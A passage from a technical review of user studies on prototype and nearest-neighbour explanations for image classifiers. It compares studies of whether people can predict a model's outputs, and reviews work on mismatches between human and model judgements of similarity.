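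Random guessing on the distinction task would score 25%. ProtoPNet's 54.5%, with a margin of error of about 9 points, is well above that, while ProtoTree's 33.8% is only a little above it. If a person's judgements on the two remaining tests were independent and equally accurate, 33.8% would mean getting each one right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same people scored 86.5% on questions about a simple example tree, so confusion about decision trees doesn't explain this result. The difficulty seems to have been judging the patches, since people's similarity ratings were almost uncorrelated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). In another version of the agreement task, people looked for the first step in ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with. They judged 52.8% of the predictions correctly, no better than chance.

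Participants seemed to overestimate how well they understood the methods. On average they rated their understanding between "fair" and "good", at 3.7 before the task and 3.8 after it. The average fell to 3.5 once they learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

### The question HIVE left out for prototypes

Kim and colleagues ran a forward simulation test only for GradCAM and BagNet, so HIVE has no direct test of forward simulation for a prototype network. Participants' answers for these two heatmap methods depended a lot on how the question was worded. Chance accuracy is again 25%.

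| Method and prediction | Chose the correct class | Chose the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, model right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| GradCAM, model wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, model right | 45.6% | 50.4% |
| BagNet, model wrong | 32.0% | 30.0% |

When the model was right, the questions about its output and the correct class had the same answer, and people scored within 5 points on both. ProtoPNet's 54.5% is therefore a plausible guess at how often people would have picked its output on the photographs it classified correctly. When the model was wrong, people using GradCAM chose its output about twice as often as the correct class. HIVE doesn't report how often people chose either one when ProtoPNet or ProtoTree was wrong, so those errors could have been as easy to predict as GradCAM's or as hard as BagNet's.

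The low scores for BagNet are surprising because its output is always the class whose heatmap has the most evidence, so people only had to pick the reddest of four pictures. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps for a model's top few classes look alike. Prototype explanations for closely related birds may have the same problem, since the patches for two sparrow species may differ by less than a person can see, even though the network's distances separate them.

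### Davoodi's objections and a direct test

Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE tested only two part-prototype networks on one dataset and relied on fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently. They also object that it marked regions with the networks' own rectangles, which can cover parts of a bird that the prototype hardly responds to.

Their most important objection is that HIVE did not follow the networks' own procedure. It sorted the prototypes by class and hid the activation values, which measure how strongly each prototype responds to the photograph. In the worked example, the pictures of the head and the wing pointed to different species, and only the activation values showed which species the network would predict. HIVE's participants had to make an equivalent choice without those values.

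Davoodi and colleagues trained six part-prototype networks on birds, cars and a seven-class set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They outlined the area where a prototype's activation exceeded 70% instead of using rectangles. They then ran three kinds of test on Mechanical Turk. Participants first had to pass a qualification test, and hidden check questions caught careless answers.

In the first test, people judged whether the marked patch was a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car. In the second, they judged whether the patch and the region it matched in a new photograph showed the same thing. In the third, forward simulation, they had to "guess the class that was picked" by the network. The next table shows the versions of the first two tests that allowed "both" and "none" as answers.

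| Network | Patch acceptable | Patch resembles matched region | Correct predictions of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% | 96.01% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 35.03% | 89.92% |
| SPARROW | 51.79% | 36.74% | 85.40% |
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% | 92.86% |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% | 48.77% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% | not tested |

The other four networks in the table are variations on ProtoPNet. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position, SPARROW is designed to learn distinct, narrow prototypes, TesNet keeps the prototypes within a class mathematically independent, and ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes. The simulation test did not include ProtoTree because its tree did not fit the display.

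Fidelity for ProtoPNet was very high, at 96.01%, but the display revealed most of the answer. For each photograph, people saw the ten most activated prototypes in order, each with its class number and a confidence level relative to the top prototype. The instructions explained that the network chooses the class based on how similar and how frequent its prototypes are.

In the worked example, the cardinal's prototypes would show 100% and 14%, and the tanager's 43% and 43%. These add up to 114 for class 1 and 86 for class 2, so anyone can answer "class 1" without looking at a bird. If eight of the ten prototypes belong to class 17, people can answer "class 17" without adding anything up. Copying labels this way also explains why people could predict ProtoPNet's output 96% of the time while judging only 40% of the matches to be alike.

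The test had no comparison group that saw only the class numbers and confidence levels, so it doesn't show how much the pictures added. It mainly shows that people can do the last step of the calculation when the display gives them the results of the earlier steps. ProtoPool's low score fits this reading. Its prototypes belong to several classes, so each one came with three class numbers, and counting no longer gave a clear answer.

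The choice of photographs also made the task easier. Davoodi and colleagues kept only those on which the network gave the same output when it used just its ten most activated prototypes. This filter is reasonable, since ten prototypes can't explain a decision that depends on hundreds, but it means the scores apply to the networks' simpler decisions. On birds, ProtoPool's output stayed the same only 12% of the time with ten prototypes and 39% of the time with 100 of its 202. ProtoPool's 48.77% therefore comes from the small share of photographs on which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce its output.

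Neither HIVE nor Davoodi and colleagues' experiment properly tests whether people can predict a model's output, because HIVE withheld the numbers that determine the output and Davoodi and colleagues supplied numbers that made it almost obvious. A forward test like Hase and Bansal's, with complete explanations shown only in the study phase, would avoid both problems.

### Choosing between the top two classes

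Several later studies show people the evidence for two classes and hide the scores. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) used this design to test a network that separates colour from shape and texture. One branch of the network receives a greyscale version of the photograph, the other receives only its colours, and the network multiplies their results. A person can see that a bird's head has the right shape for a species but the wrong colour. An ordinary prototype mixes these features, so people can't tell which one caused the match.

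Sixty people on the crowdsourcing site Clickworker each answered ten questions, predicting a model's decision from the evidence for its two most probable classes. Half saw explanations from LucidPPN, and half saw explanations from PIP-Net, a network whose prototypes can belong to several classes and are each shown as ten example patches. People were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net (p = .044, one-sided). Guessing would score 50%.

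This is a forward simulation question, but Pach and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The model's decision was therefore always the true species, so a person could answer correctly by matching the bird to whichever set of patches looked more like it. Pach and colleagues write in their method section that people predicted the model's decision, and in their introduction that people identified the ground truth more accurately. The data can't show which of the two people did.

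*InfoDisent* (2024) reports a similar test of a method that adds prototype-like explanations to an existing network by retraining only its final layers. Sixty people per dataset saw a photograph with explanations for its two most activated classes and decided which class the model had chosen. They were right 64.7% of the time on birds and 59.3% on ImageNet. Here the photographs were drawn at random from the test set, so they presumably included some that the model misclassified. Even so, someone who always recognised the true species would have matched the model more often than the participants did, because the method's versions label about 78% to 84% of the bird photographs correctly.

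The same paper repeated HIVE's agreement task. On bird images, participants accepted 80.7% of correct predictions and 57.3% of incorrect ones, similar to ProtoPNet's results in HIVE.

It also lists scores from earlier studies next to its own. In a study from *This Looks Like Those* (2023), ProtoPNet's users scored 51.5%, not significantly better than guessing. Users of that paper's own method, ProtoConcepts, which shows several patches for each prototype instead of one, scored 62.1%. About 50 people from Mechanical Turk took each survey, and the difference was significant (p = .003). The two displays can be compared fairly within that study, but ranking all the methods in the combined list would not be fair because the studies used different photographs and recruited different people.

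ProtoPNet's scores range from 51.5% to 96.01% across studies, and much of the difference comes from what participants were asked. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) reports an even higher score from a small study in which fifteen people saw prototypes and guessed which of ten familiar classes they came from. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, whose early tests often use patches from other classes. The task measured whether people could recognise the object in the patches, since they saw no new photograph and had no model output to predict.

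### Consistent prototypes and matching regions

Recent human studies have mostly shifted from the network's output to the quality of individual prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) addresses prototypes that mix several things, such as a bird's head and its wing. Its method, YoursProtoP, lets a person sort the patches of a mixed prototype into two groups. It then copies the prototype and trains one copy on each group, leaving almost all of the network unchanged.

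The researchers recruited 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets, and showed them the ten prototypes that an automatic search had ranked as the most mixed. Participants judged 91.7% of the bird prototypes, 86.1% of the car prototypes and 70.6% of the pet prototypes to be inconsistent. After the prototypes were split, participants rated 88.3%, 84.2% and 80.4% as more consistent.

Those ratings came from people who had just done the sorting, and nobody rated a random split for comparison. The study also didn't test whether consistent prototypes make the network easier to predict. They might, because someone who knows that a prototype responds only to heads knows where to look in the next photograph.

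*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) explains an existing classifier with generated pictures, each adjusted until it strongly activates one feature of the classifier. The result looks like a prototype explanation, but the pictures don't show real cases. People rated how similar the pictures were to the photograph and how coherent each set looked.

Participants also chose which of two sets of pictures better matched the photograph, one from the classes that the classifier activated most strongly and the other from random classes. They chose the strongly activated set 73% of the time on ImageNet. The task is close to predicting the classifier's output, but anyone who recognises a tortoise in the photograph can reject pictures of an unrelated object. Borycki and colleagues list the score beside InfoDisent's 59%, although InfoDisent's participants had the harder task of choosing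 between the model's top two classes.

Among these newer studies, the question closest to simulation is about image regions. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) assigns every patch of a photograph to exactly one of 1,024 learned concepts, such as a wheel or a beak, and uses at most 16 concepts per photograph. It learns the concepts without class labels, and a simple classifier can then use them to name the object.

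The study showed 120 people a prototype and asked them which of four regions in a new photograph it corresponded to. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with CFM, a method that links its concepts to words. They also rated DisParQ's prototypes as the most consistent.

This task does ask people to predict something about the model on a photograph they have not seen explained, and they can answer without knowing the object's name. But it covers only the matching step. In the cardinal example, a person could match every head and wing correctly and still not know the output, which depends on the weights and how close each match is. Pardyl and colleagues examined that later step by computer, removing one concept at a time and measuring how much the predicted class's score fell. The four most important concepts accounted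 for 56% to 100% of the total drop in their examples. With so few concepts to track, people might also be able to predict the class, but the study didn't ask them to.

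## When the model and the reader disagree about similarity

The model's measure of distance determines which neighbours and prototypes are shown, but the reader judges similarity by eye. When the two disagree, an accurate explanation of the model can still lead the reader to predict its output incorrectly.

### How an accurate neighbour misleads

Suppose a model sorts insects into butterflies and moths. Each insect has two measurements between 0 and 1, one for its wing pattern and one for its colour. The model uses only the pattern, and outputs "butterfly" when the pattern is 0.5 or more. A new insect has a pattern value of 0.55 and a colour value of 0.9. The display shows the butterfly and the moth closest to it by the model's measure.

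| Example | Pattern and colour | Difference in pattern | Difference in colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest butterfly | (0.57, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Closest moth | (0.40, 0.88) | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The model outputs "butterfly". The reader notices that the moth is almost exactly the same colour as the new insect and the butterfly isn't, so they answer "moth". Both examples are correct for this model, but nothing on the screen shows that the model ignores colour.

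A reader who used both measurements would make the same mistake. With equal weights, the new insect is 0.80 from the butterfly and 0.15 from the moth. The butterfly would be closer only if the squared difference in pattern counted more than about 29 times as much as the squared difference in colour.

People can shift their weights in this way. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites two classic findings from psychology. Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that distances cannot represent human similarity, because people's judgements are asymmetric and change with context. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances match these judgements very well if each dimension gets a weight that suits the context. A reader who saw many insects with the model's outputs might therefore learn to ignore colour, but one pair of pictures gives them little reason to.

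Models and people often disagree about similarity in real systems. In the HIVE experiments, people's similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores, and Elhadri and colleagues list this gap as an unsolved problem for part-prototype networks. *Aligned Machine* (2026) finds that the similarity scores of widely used text and multimodal models also often differ from people's judgements of which items are more alike.

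### Pictures that only the network tells apart

Explaining a decision by pointing to a resemblance works only if the listener sees it too. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that ProtoPNet's explanations therefore make sense only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person finds them similar. They then altered bird photographs to make the network score different-looking patches as similar and similar-looking patches as different.

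One experiment started with a photograph that the network classified correctly. The network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head of the bird in the photograph. The researchers then searched for pixel changes, of at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, that would move the match somewhere else. A person could not see the changes, but the network now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before. It still identified the species correctly.

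They tried this on 200 photographs, attacking the five most similar prototypes in each, and counted a success if any of the five moved. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photographs for one network and 93.0% for another. This criterion is generous, since a 65% success rate per prototype would be enough to reach 99.5% if the attempts were independent. Training the networks on altered images reduced the success rates to 34% and 27%, but it also reduced the networks' accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

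This attack would hurt someone who used the explanation to predict what happens after an edit, but not someone who only had to name the species, because the output stayed the same. A reader who believed the network had found the head on the stomach would expect a change to the stomach to matter, while a reader shown the original photograph would expect it not to matter.

In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files and left the rest unchanged, as might happen without a deliberate attack if a dataset came from two sources. Three networks trained on the mixture correctly classified 80% to 82% of test photographs when the same species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% of the original test photographs. The networks had learned to use traces of compression to identify species, although the prototype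 displays showed only ordinary-looking birds.

These figures limit how well people could have predicted the networks' outputs. Photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so accuracy on the compressed half must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. Removing the compression therefore changed the output for at least that share of these photographs. Anyone who expected two copies that look alike to get the same output would have been wrong for most of them. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, nearly closed the accuracy gap and made the similarity scores steadier.

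Hoffmann and colleagues did not recruit participants, so their claim that the pictures look alike to people rests on their own inspection and on how small the changes were. They describe their work as a call for caution and accept that prototypes are often useful. A later paper by other researchers, *Birds look like cars* (2025), describes a more extreme mismatch between model and human similarity, in a bird classifier that is 85% accurate although all its prototypes are pictures of cars.

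People and networks can disagree about similarity even because of a visible feature such as colour. When Pach and colleagues randomly rotated the hues in bird photographs while preserving their brightness, PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%. Its output must have changed on at least 30.9% of the photographs, though every bird kept its shape. Pach and colleagues cite evidence that networks rely more on texture and colour, while people rely more on shape. The insect example was the reverse, since the reader relied on colour and the model did not.

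### Training a classifier on people's judgements

One remedy is to change the model so that people also see its neighbours as similar. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) did this by training a network jointly on labelled pictures and triplets. Each triplet records which of two pictures a person judged more similar to a reference picture.

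The network learns by reducing a combined loss,

λ × (classification loss) + (1 − λ) × (triplet loss).

The classification loss is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. For a reference *r*, the picture *s* that the person chose and the other picture *o*, the triplet loss is

max(*d*(*r*, *s*) − *d*(*r*, *o*) + 1, 0),

where *d* is straight-line distance between representations. The loss reaches zero only when the chosen picture is closer than the other by at least 1. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5. At 1 the method is ordinary classifier training, and at 0 the network learns only similarity and can't output labels.

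In the insect example, the reader would choose the moth as more similar to the new insect. With the model's distances, the loss for this triplet is 0.15 − 0.02 + 1 = 1.13, so training would push the network to take account of colour. But if the new insect is a butterfly, training would also pull it towards a moth, which works against the classification loss. Liu and colleagues call such triplets classification-inconsistent. These triplets made up about 16% of the judgements on butterflies and moths and 21% of those on chest X-rays. The version of the model tested with people on butterflies was trained without them.

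Liu and colleagues generated pictures of two fictional insects whose labels depended on head and body size but not on tail length or texture, and wrote a program to simulate the reader. When the program weighted all four features equally, it chose the correct label from the closest examples in each class 92.9% of the time with the ordinary network and 100% with the retrained one. When it used only tail length and texture, the figures were 75.3% and 75.9%. This suggests that retraining can't do much for a reader who ignores the features that matter, such as one who matches insects by colour alone.

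They also checked whether the triplets only repeated the information in the labels. When they built triplets from the labels, always treating two pictures of the same class as more similar than two of different classes, the program's accuracy fell to 72.3%, below the ordinary network's 89.7% in that setting. Accuracy rose to 96.0% with triplets that compared two pictures of the same class and so contained no information about labels.

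### What people did with the new neighbours

The human experiments used two tasks, telling butterflies from moths in photographs and telling pneumonia from normal lungs in chest X-rays. The insect task had 200 photographs, 40 of which were test items. For each test picture, participants saw one training picture from each class, but not the model's output, and chose a class. They were online workers without medical training, 30 for each version of the insect task and about 50 for each version of the X-ray task.

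| Training pictures shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Closest in each class, ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random picture from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Closest in each class, retrained classifier | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Closest in predicted class and furthest in the other, ordinary classifier | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Closest in predicted class and furthest in the other, retrained classifier | 97.8% | 90.0% |

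The ordinary classifier was right on 97.5% of the butterfly and moth photographs, yet its nearest neighbours led people to worse answers than random pictures did. On the X-rays, its neighbours did no better than random pictures (p = .39). Retraining the classifier raised people's accuracy by 34.8 points on insects and 15.3 on X-rays. No group worked without example pictures, so the study doesn't show how accurate people would have been without them.

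These scores are decision accuracies, but in this case fidelity cannot have been very different. Let *a* again be the model's accuracy on the test items, and let *q* be a person's accuracy on the items that the model gets wrong. With two classes, the person matches the model on every item of that kind that they get wrong, so

fidelity − decision accuracy = (1 − *a*) × (1 − 2*q*).

Since *q* lies between 0 and 1, a person's score against the truth and their fidelity to the model can differ by at most 1 − *a*. With a model accuracy of 97.5%, or 39 of the 40 photographs, the difference is at most 2.5 percentage points. Someone who scored 60.5% against the truth would have a fidelity between 58.0% and 63.0%, and someone who scored 95.3% would have a fidelity between 92.8% and 97.8%. On the X-rays, the ordinary classifier's accuracy was 97.3% and the retrained versions' ranged from 95.4% to 97.1%,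 so the difference is at most 4.6 points.

The retrained classifier's neighbours helped people match its output more often, by about 30 points or more on insects. But this gain is not evidence that they understood how the classifier works. The classifier made only one error on the 40 photographs, so a person who had just learned to recognise moths would match it almost perfectly. A balanced test would distinguish understanding the classifier from recognising moths, but Liu and colleagues' test set was too small to provide one.

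### Why raters hardly noticed the difference

If retraining produces neighbours that people see as more similar to the test image, people should choose them in a direct comparison. Liu and colleagues showed 30 workers each test photograph with two neighbours from the predicted class, one chosen by each classifier, and asked which was closer to it. The workers preferred the retrained classifier's neighbour 53.2% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance (p = .041). On X-rays the figure was 51.6%, which chance could easily produce (p = .379). Yet accuracy rose by 34.8 points on the photographs and 15.3 points on the X-rays.

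The two questions measure different things. For example, raters compared two butterflies, while people choosing a class compared a butterfly with a moth. A person can get the class right because the butterfly looks more similar than before or because the moth looks less similar.

A rough calculation shows that better butterfly pictures alone can't explain the result. Suppose the moths were the same in both displays and people always chose the class of the more similar picture. To move 34.8% of answers from wrong to right, the retrained classifier's butterfly would have had to look more similar on at least 34.8% of trials. If raters were split evenly on the rest, they would have preferred it about 67% of the time.

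The table also supports the conclusion that the picture shown from the other class matters a great deal. With the ordinary classifier, replacing the closest picture in the other class with the furthest raised accuracy on insects from 60.5% to 79.5%, while the picture from the predicted class stayed the same.

It is less clear how retraining changed those pictures. The simulated judge that Liu and colleagues trained on human triplets rated the retrained classifier's example from the other class as the closer one 97.5% of the time. This suggests that the simplest explanation, that the retrained classifier's closest moth looked less like the test butterfly, is wrong. If the judge was right, people may have benefited from a moth that matched the butterfly in colour and pose, because the wing pattern then stood out as the remaining difference.

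However, the simulated judge did not match people well in this study. It chose the retrained classifier's neighbour from the predicted class 70% of the time, compared with 53% for people. It also scored 87.5% with both the ordinary and the retrained classifier's pictures, while people scored 60.5% and 95.3%, respectively. Asking people to rate the pictures from the other class would have settled the matter, but the raters saw only pictures from the predicted class.

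### Persuasion and faithful evidence

An easier way to get neighbours that look convincing is to leave the classifier unchanged and pick examples with a second model trained only on human similarity judgments. Liu and colleagues warn that this would be "persuasion rather than justification", because the examples would come from a representation that the classifier doesn't use.

In the insect example, a search by colour within the predicted class would find a butterfly that looks just like the new insect, and the reader would correctly answer "butterfly". If the new insect's pattern were 0.45 instead, the model would output "moth", and the same search would find a moth of the same colour. The reader would find both examples convincing and conclude that the model goes by colour.

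Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, offer a way to measure faithfulness that doesn't depend on how convincing an example looks. An explanation's consistency at a given input is the chance that another input with the same explanation gets the same output. For nearest-neighbour explanations, this means collecting all the inputs for which the system would show a particular example and checking whether the model gives them the same output.

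Suppose insects' patterns and colours are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and the system can show only the butterfly with pattern 0.57 and colour 0.1 or the moth with pattern 0.40 and colour 0.88. If it chooses the closer match by pattern, it shows the butterfly for every insect with a pattern above 0.485, and the model classifies 97% of those insects as butterflies. If it chooses by colour, it shows the butterfly for every insect with a colour below 0.49, and the model classifies half of those as butterflies. Readers would find the colour-matched butterfly more similar to the insect, but it would give them no information about the model's output.

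Averaged over all inputs, consistency equals the forward simulation accuracy of a guesser who sees only the example and picks each label as often as the model outputs it for inputs with that example. A person who also sees the input may do better, and a person who misreads the example will do worse, so consistency measures the information available in an example rather than how well people use it. Consistency also depends on which inputs occur in use, as Dasgupta and colleagues stress.

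Liu and colleagues avoid the second model by using one representation for both purposes, so the neighbours come from the classifier that produces the label. The drawback is that this classifier has been retrained and differs from the original. On butterflies and moths, the original and retrained classifiers were each right on 39 of 40 photographs, so they gave different labels on at most two. But Hoffmann and colleagues showed with compressed photographs that a network can give the right label for reasons no one would guess, and neighbours from the retrained classifier can't reveal such reasons in the original.

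The displays with the highest scores in the table are also the least neutral. They show the closest picture in the predicted class beside the furthest picture in the other class, which makes the model's label look obvious whether or not it is correct. This would reveal the answer in a forward simulation test and steer people towards the model's mistakes in a real decision. The steering hardly affected the insect scores because the model made only one mistake. Liu and colleagues say the display may be unethical in practice, and they used it only to check how well each representation matched human perception.

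Convincing neighbours can also hide errors, as when similar-looking dogs led people to accept the wrong breed. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) instead chose neighbours that looked less like the input. They computed a median image for each class of handwritten Kannada digit, then picked the training digits from the predicted class that were closest to its median in the regions that mattered to the network. The formula for ranking candidates does not include the new digit.

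In one study, 98 English speakers rated how correct a network's labels were for 36 digits, half of them misclassified. People who saw typical digits as explanations rated the wrong labels at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for people who saw ordinary nearest neighbours. Ratings of correct labels were almost identical (4.33 and 4.35). The typical digits helped people notice when a new digit didn't belong to the class the network had assigned, but they would give little idea of why the network had chosen that class or which other digits it would get wrong.

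### Whether closer agreement helps people predict

Several groups have trained networks to match people's judgments of similarity, usually with a test in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports that, at one level of difficulty, fine-tuned networks matched people's choices 65.7% to 68.6% of the time, while people matched one another 61.9% of the time, so the networks gave the typical answer more often than individual people did. However, a person might agree with a network about similarity and still be unable to predict its labels, which this test doesn't measure.

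*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a teaching experiment in which items were arranged on a grid, with similar items near each other. A computer teacher that knew the labels revealed one example of each class, and 480 people labelled the remaining items. The researchers shuffled the teacher's grid so that its similarities differed from the learner's. People generally learned more from a teacher whose grid resembled their own. They learned about as much from a teacher that made no errors but had an alignment score of 0.3 as from one that mislabelled 40% of items but had a score of 0.8.

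The pattern was weaker when each class filled a column of the grid, because many people then stopped labelling items by their nearest example. People's answers were also scored against the true labels. Scoring them against the error-prone teacher's labels would have made this a forward simulation test, and the two scores could differ a lot when the teacher is wrong on 40% of items.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to predict where a network's features would respond in an image. They used a second, simpler network to break each of six image networks' representations into thousands of features. For each feature tested, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, heatmaps of where it responded and a synthetic picture designed to activate it. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the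 feature to respond. A score of 50 meant chance, and 100 meant the point where the feature responded most strongly.

The six networks scored between 71 and 86. Networks tended to score higher when their measures of broad similarity agreed more with people's judgments, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass (rank correlation of 0.84, p = .036). Agreement about fine distinctions, such as how alike two butterflies are, was not reliably linked to the scores. Liu and colleagues' triplets about butterflies and moths mostly involved fine distinctions, so the two studies don't obviously support each other.

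Six networks are very few for a correlation. A second measure of broad similarity gave a correlation of 0.71, which was not significant. Networks whose features responded to small, well-defined regions also scored higher (a correlation of 0.91), and this may be the real cause. People's confidence was also a poor guide, since they felt most certain about the features of DINOv2, the network with the lowest score for clicks.

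Colin and colleagues also found a weakness in an older test, in which people see pictures that activate a feature strongly and pictures that hardly activate it, then choose which of two new pictures activates it. When they replaced the strongly activating pictures with middling ones that carry almost no information, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. Participants could rule out an answer by knowing what the feature did not respond to. Displays that show one example from each of two classes allow the same shortcut, because a reader who is sure the insect is not the moth shown can answer "butterfly" without learning anything from the butterfly example.

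Clicking on the right region is also only part of predicting a label. The six networks differed in their training data and methods as well as in how well they agreed with people. A cleaner test would be to retrain a single network on human judgements, as Liu and colleagues did, and then ask people to predict the labels that the original and retrained versions give on a balanced set.

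## Typical examples or closest examples: two displays compared

Most of the displays described so far show examples chosen by their distance from the input. A display can instead show the most typical members of a class, whatever the input looks like. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) compared the two approaches on QuickDraw, an online platform where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it.

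Suppose QuickDraw asks for a lighthouse, and the network mistakes the player's tall, thin sketch for a candle. A normative display shows typical drawings of lighthouses from the training set, because the player meant to draw a lighthouse. A comparative display shows the training drawings closest to the player's sketch, which might be two candles and one unusually thin lighthouse.

In QuickDraw, the correct answer is known because the game chooses the object the player draws. An app that names birds from photographs has no record of the true species, so it can only show typical birds of the species it predicts. When the prediction is wrong, those birds will be typical of the wrong species. Showing them can still be useful, since Ford and Keane's typical digits helped people notice wrong labels.

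### What a viewer could infer about the next output

To see how the displays differ, suppose the network uses only the ratio of a drawing's height to its width. It outputs "candle" if the ratio is above 6 and "lighthouse" otherwise. The player's sketch has a ratio of 6.5, and the player wants to know where the border is.

| Display | Training drawings | Where the border could be | Halfway guess |
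|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | Lighthouses at 3.5, 4 and 4.5 | Between 4.5 and 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Comparative | Candles at 6.3 and 6.6, lighthouse at 5.9 | Between 5.9 and 6.3 | 6.1 |

With the normative display, the player's own failed sketch sets the upper limit. If the next sketch has a ratio of 5.8, a player who saw the normative display would predict "candle", while one who saw the comparative display would correctly predict "lighthouse". If new sketches had ratios spread evenly between 2 and 10, players who saw the normative display would be wrong for ratios between 5.5 and 6, which is 6.25% of sketches. Players who saw the comparative display would be wrong only between 6 and 6.1, or 1.25% of sketches.

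The comparative display works this well only because the neighbours come from both sides of the border. If all three were candles, the player would learn only that the border was below 6.3. The training labels can also mislead, because they record what each person meant to draw, not the network's output. If the thin lighthouse had a ratio of 6.2, the network would call it a candle, but a player who trusted its label would place the border above 6.2. Printing the network's output beside each training drawing would prevent this mistake.

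A real network uses hundreds of numbers, so its border has no single position, and a few neighbours show where it lies only near one sketch. Typical drawings reveal little about the border, but a player who copies one can be fairly confident that the next output will be "lighthouse". Comparative displays should therefore be more useful for predicting the effect of small changes, as in counterfactual simulation, and normative displays for predicting the output on a new, ordinary drawing.

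### How QuickDraw users felt about the network

Cai and colleagues showed their explanations to 1,150 QuickDraw users. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who received normative explanations felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative explanations did not always improve people's perceptions of the system. Cai and colleagues suggest that the closest drawings sometimes exposed the network's limitations and may have surprised people.

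These results describe participants' perceptions. Participants didn't have to predict what the network would output for another drawing, so the study doesn't show which display improves fidelity. People who see neat lighthouses beside their failed sketch may decide that they drew badly. That would make the network seem more capable without teaching them anything about how it distinguishes lighthouses from candles.

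The lower ratings could even accompany better predictions. Someone who is surprised that the network puts a lighthouse among the candles has learned something about the network, so they might trust it less but predict its next mistake more accurately. An experiment would need to measure both perceptions and predictions to find out.

Later work sometimes cites the study for more than it showed. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that comparative examples reveal an AI system's limitations more effectively than normative ones, but Cai and colleagues offered the exposure of limitations only as a possible reason for the ratings. Microsoft's design guidance recommends showing users similar examples and lists the QuickDraw study as one of two references. One benefit it gives is that understanding a system's reasoning enables people to predict its behaviour,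 which the study didn't test.

### Five neighbours from one class or from five

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared two displays by measuring performance instead of perceptions. Its method, probable-class nearest neighbours, shows the closest training photograph from each of the classes that a classifier ranks as most probable. The usual display shows neighbours from the predicted class alone. Both displays contained five photographs, so the number of examples can't explain any difference between them.

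The photographs showed birds from 200 species. The researchers used 300 photographs that their system had labelled correctly and 300 that it had labelled wrongly. Each participant saw 30 of these, one at a time, and judged whether the label was right, a task called error detection. Thirty-three participants saw neighbours from one class, and 27 saw neighbours from five classes.

| Measure | Five neighbours from the predicted class | One neighbour from each of five classes |
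|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| All judgements correct | 54.55% | 64.58% |

The one-class group accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong labels. In one example, the classifier had labelled a bird a Caspian tern, and the five Caspian terns beside it looked so similar that people had little reason to reject the label. When a label is wrong, a display of only the predicted class leaves out the true species, but a display of several classes usually includes it, because even the original classifier ranked the true species among its ten most probable 98.63% of the time.

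The overall 10-point improvement is probably slightly too large. The one-class group's scores on right and wrong labels average out to 54.55% only if about 47% of the labels it judged were right. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, that group would have scored about 56.6% and the other about 64.5%, a difference of 8 points.

Much of this improvement could come from people becoming more suspicious of labels in general, as in the Bayesian Teaching experiment. With five classes, the odds that a person would reject a label rose about 3.4-fold when the label was wrong and about 2.6-fold when it was right. The difference between these increases is not statistically significant in a rough test that treats every answer as independent (p ≈ .26).

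Which display leads to more accurate judgements also depends on the share of correct labels in the test. At the rates in the table, the two displays would lead to equally accurate judgements if the system were right about 71% of the time. The system was right on 88.59% of the test photographs. At that rate, people would judge about 83% of labels correctly with the one-class display and 76% with the five-class display. Someone who accepted every label would be right 88.59% of the time.

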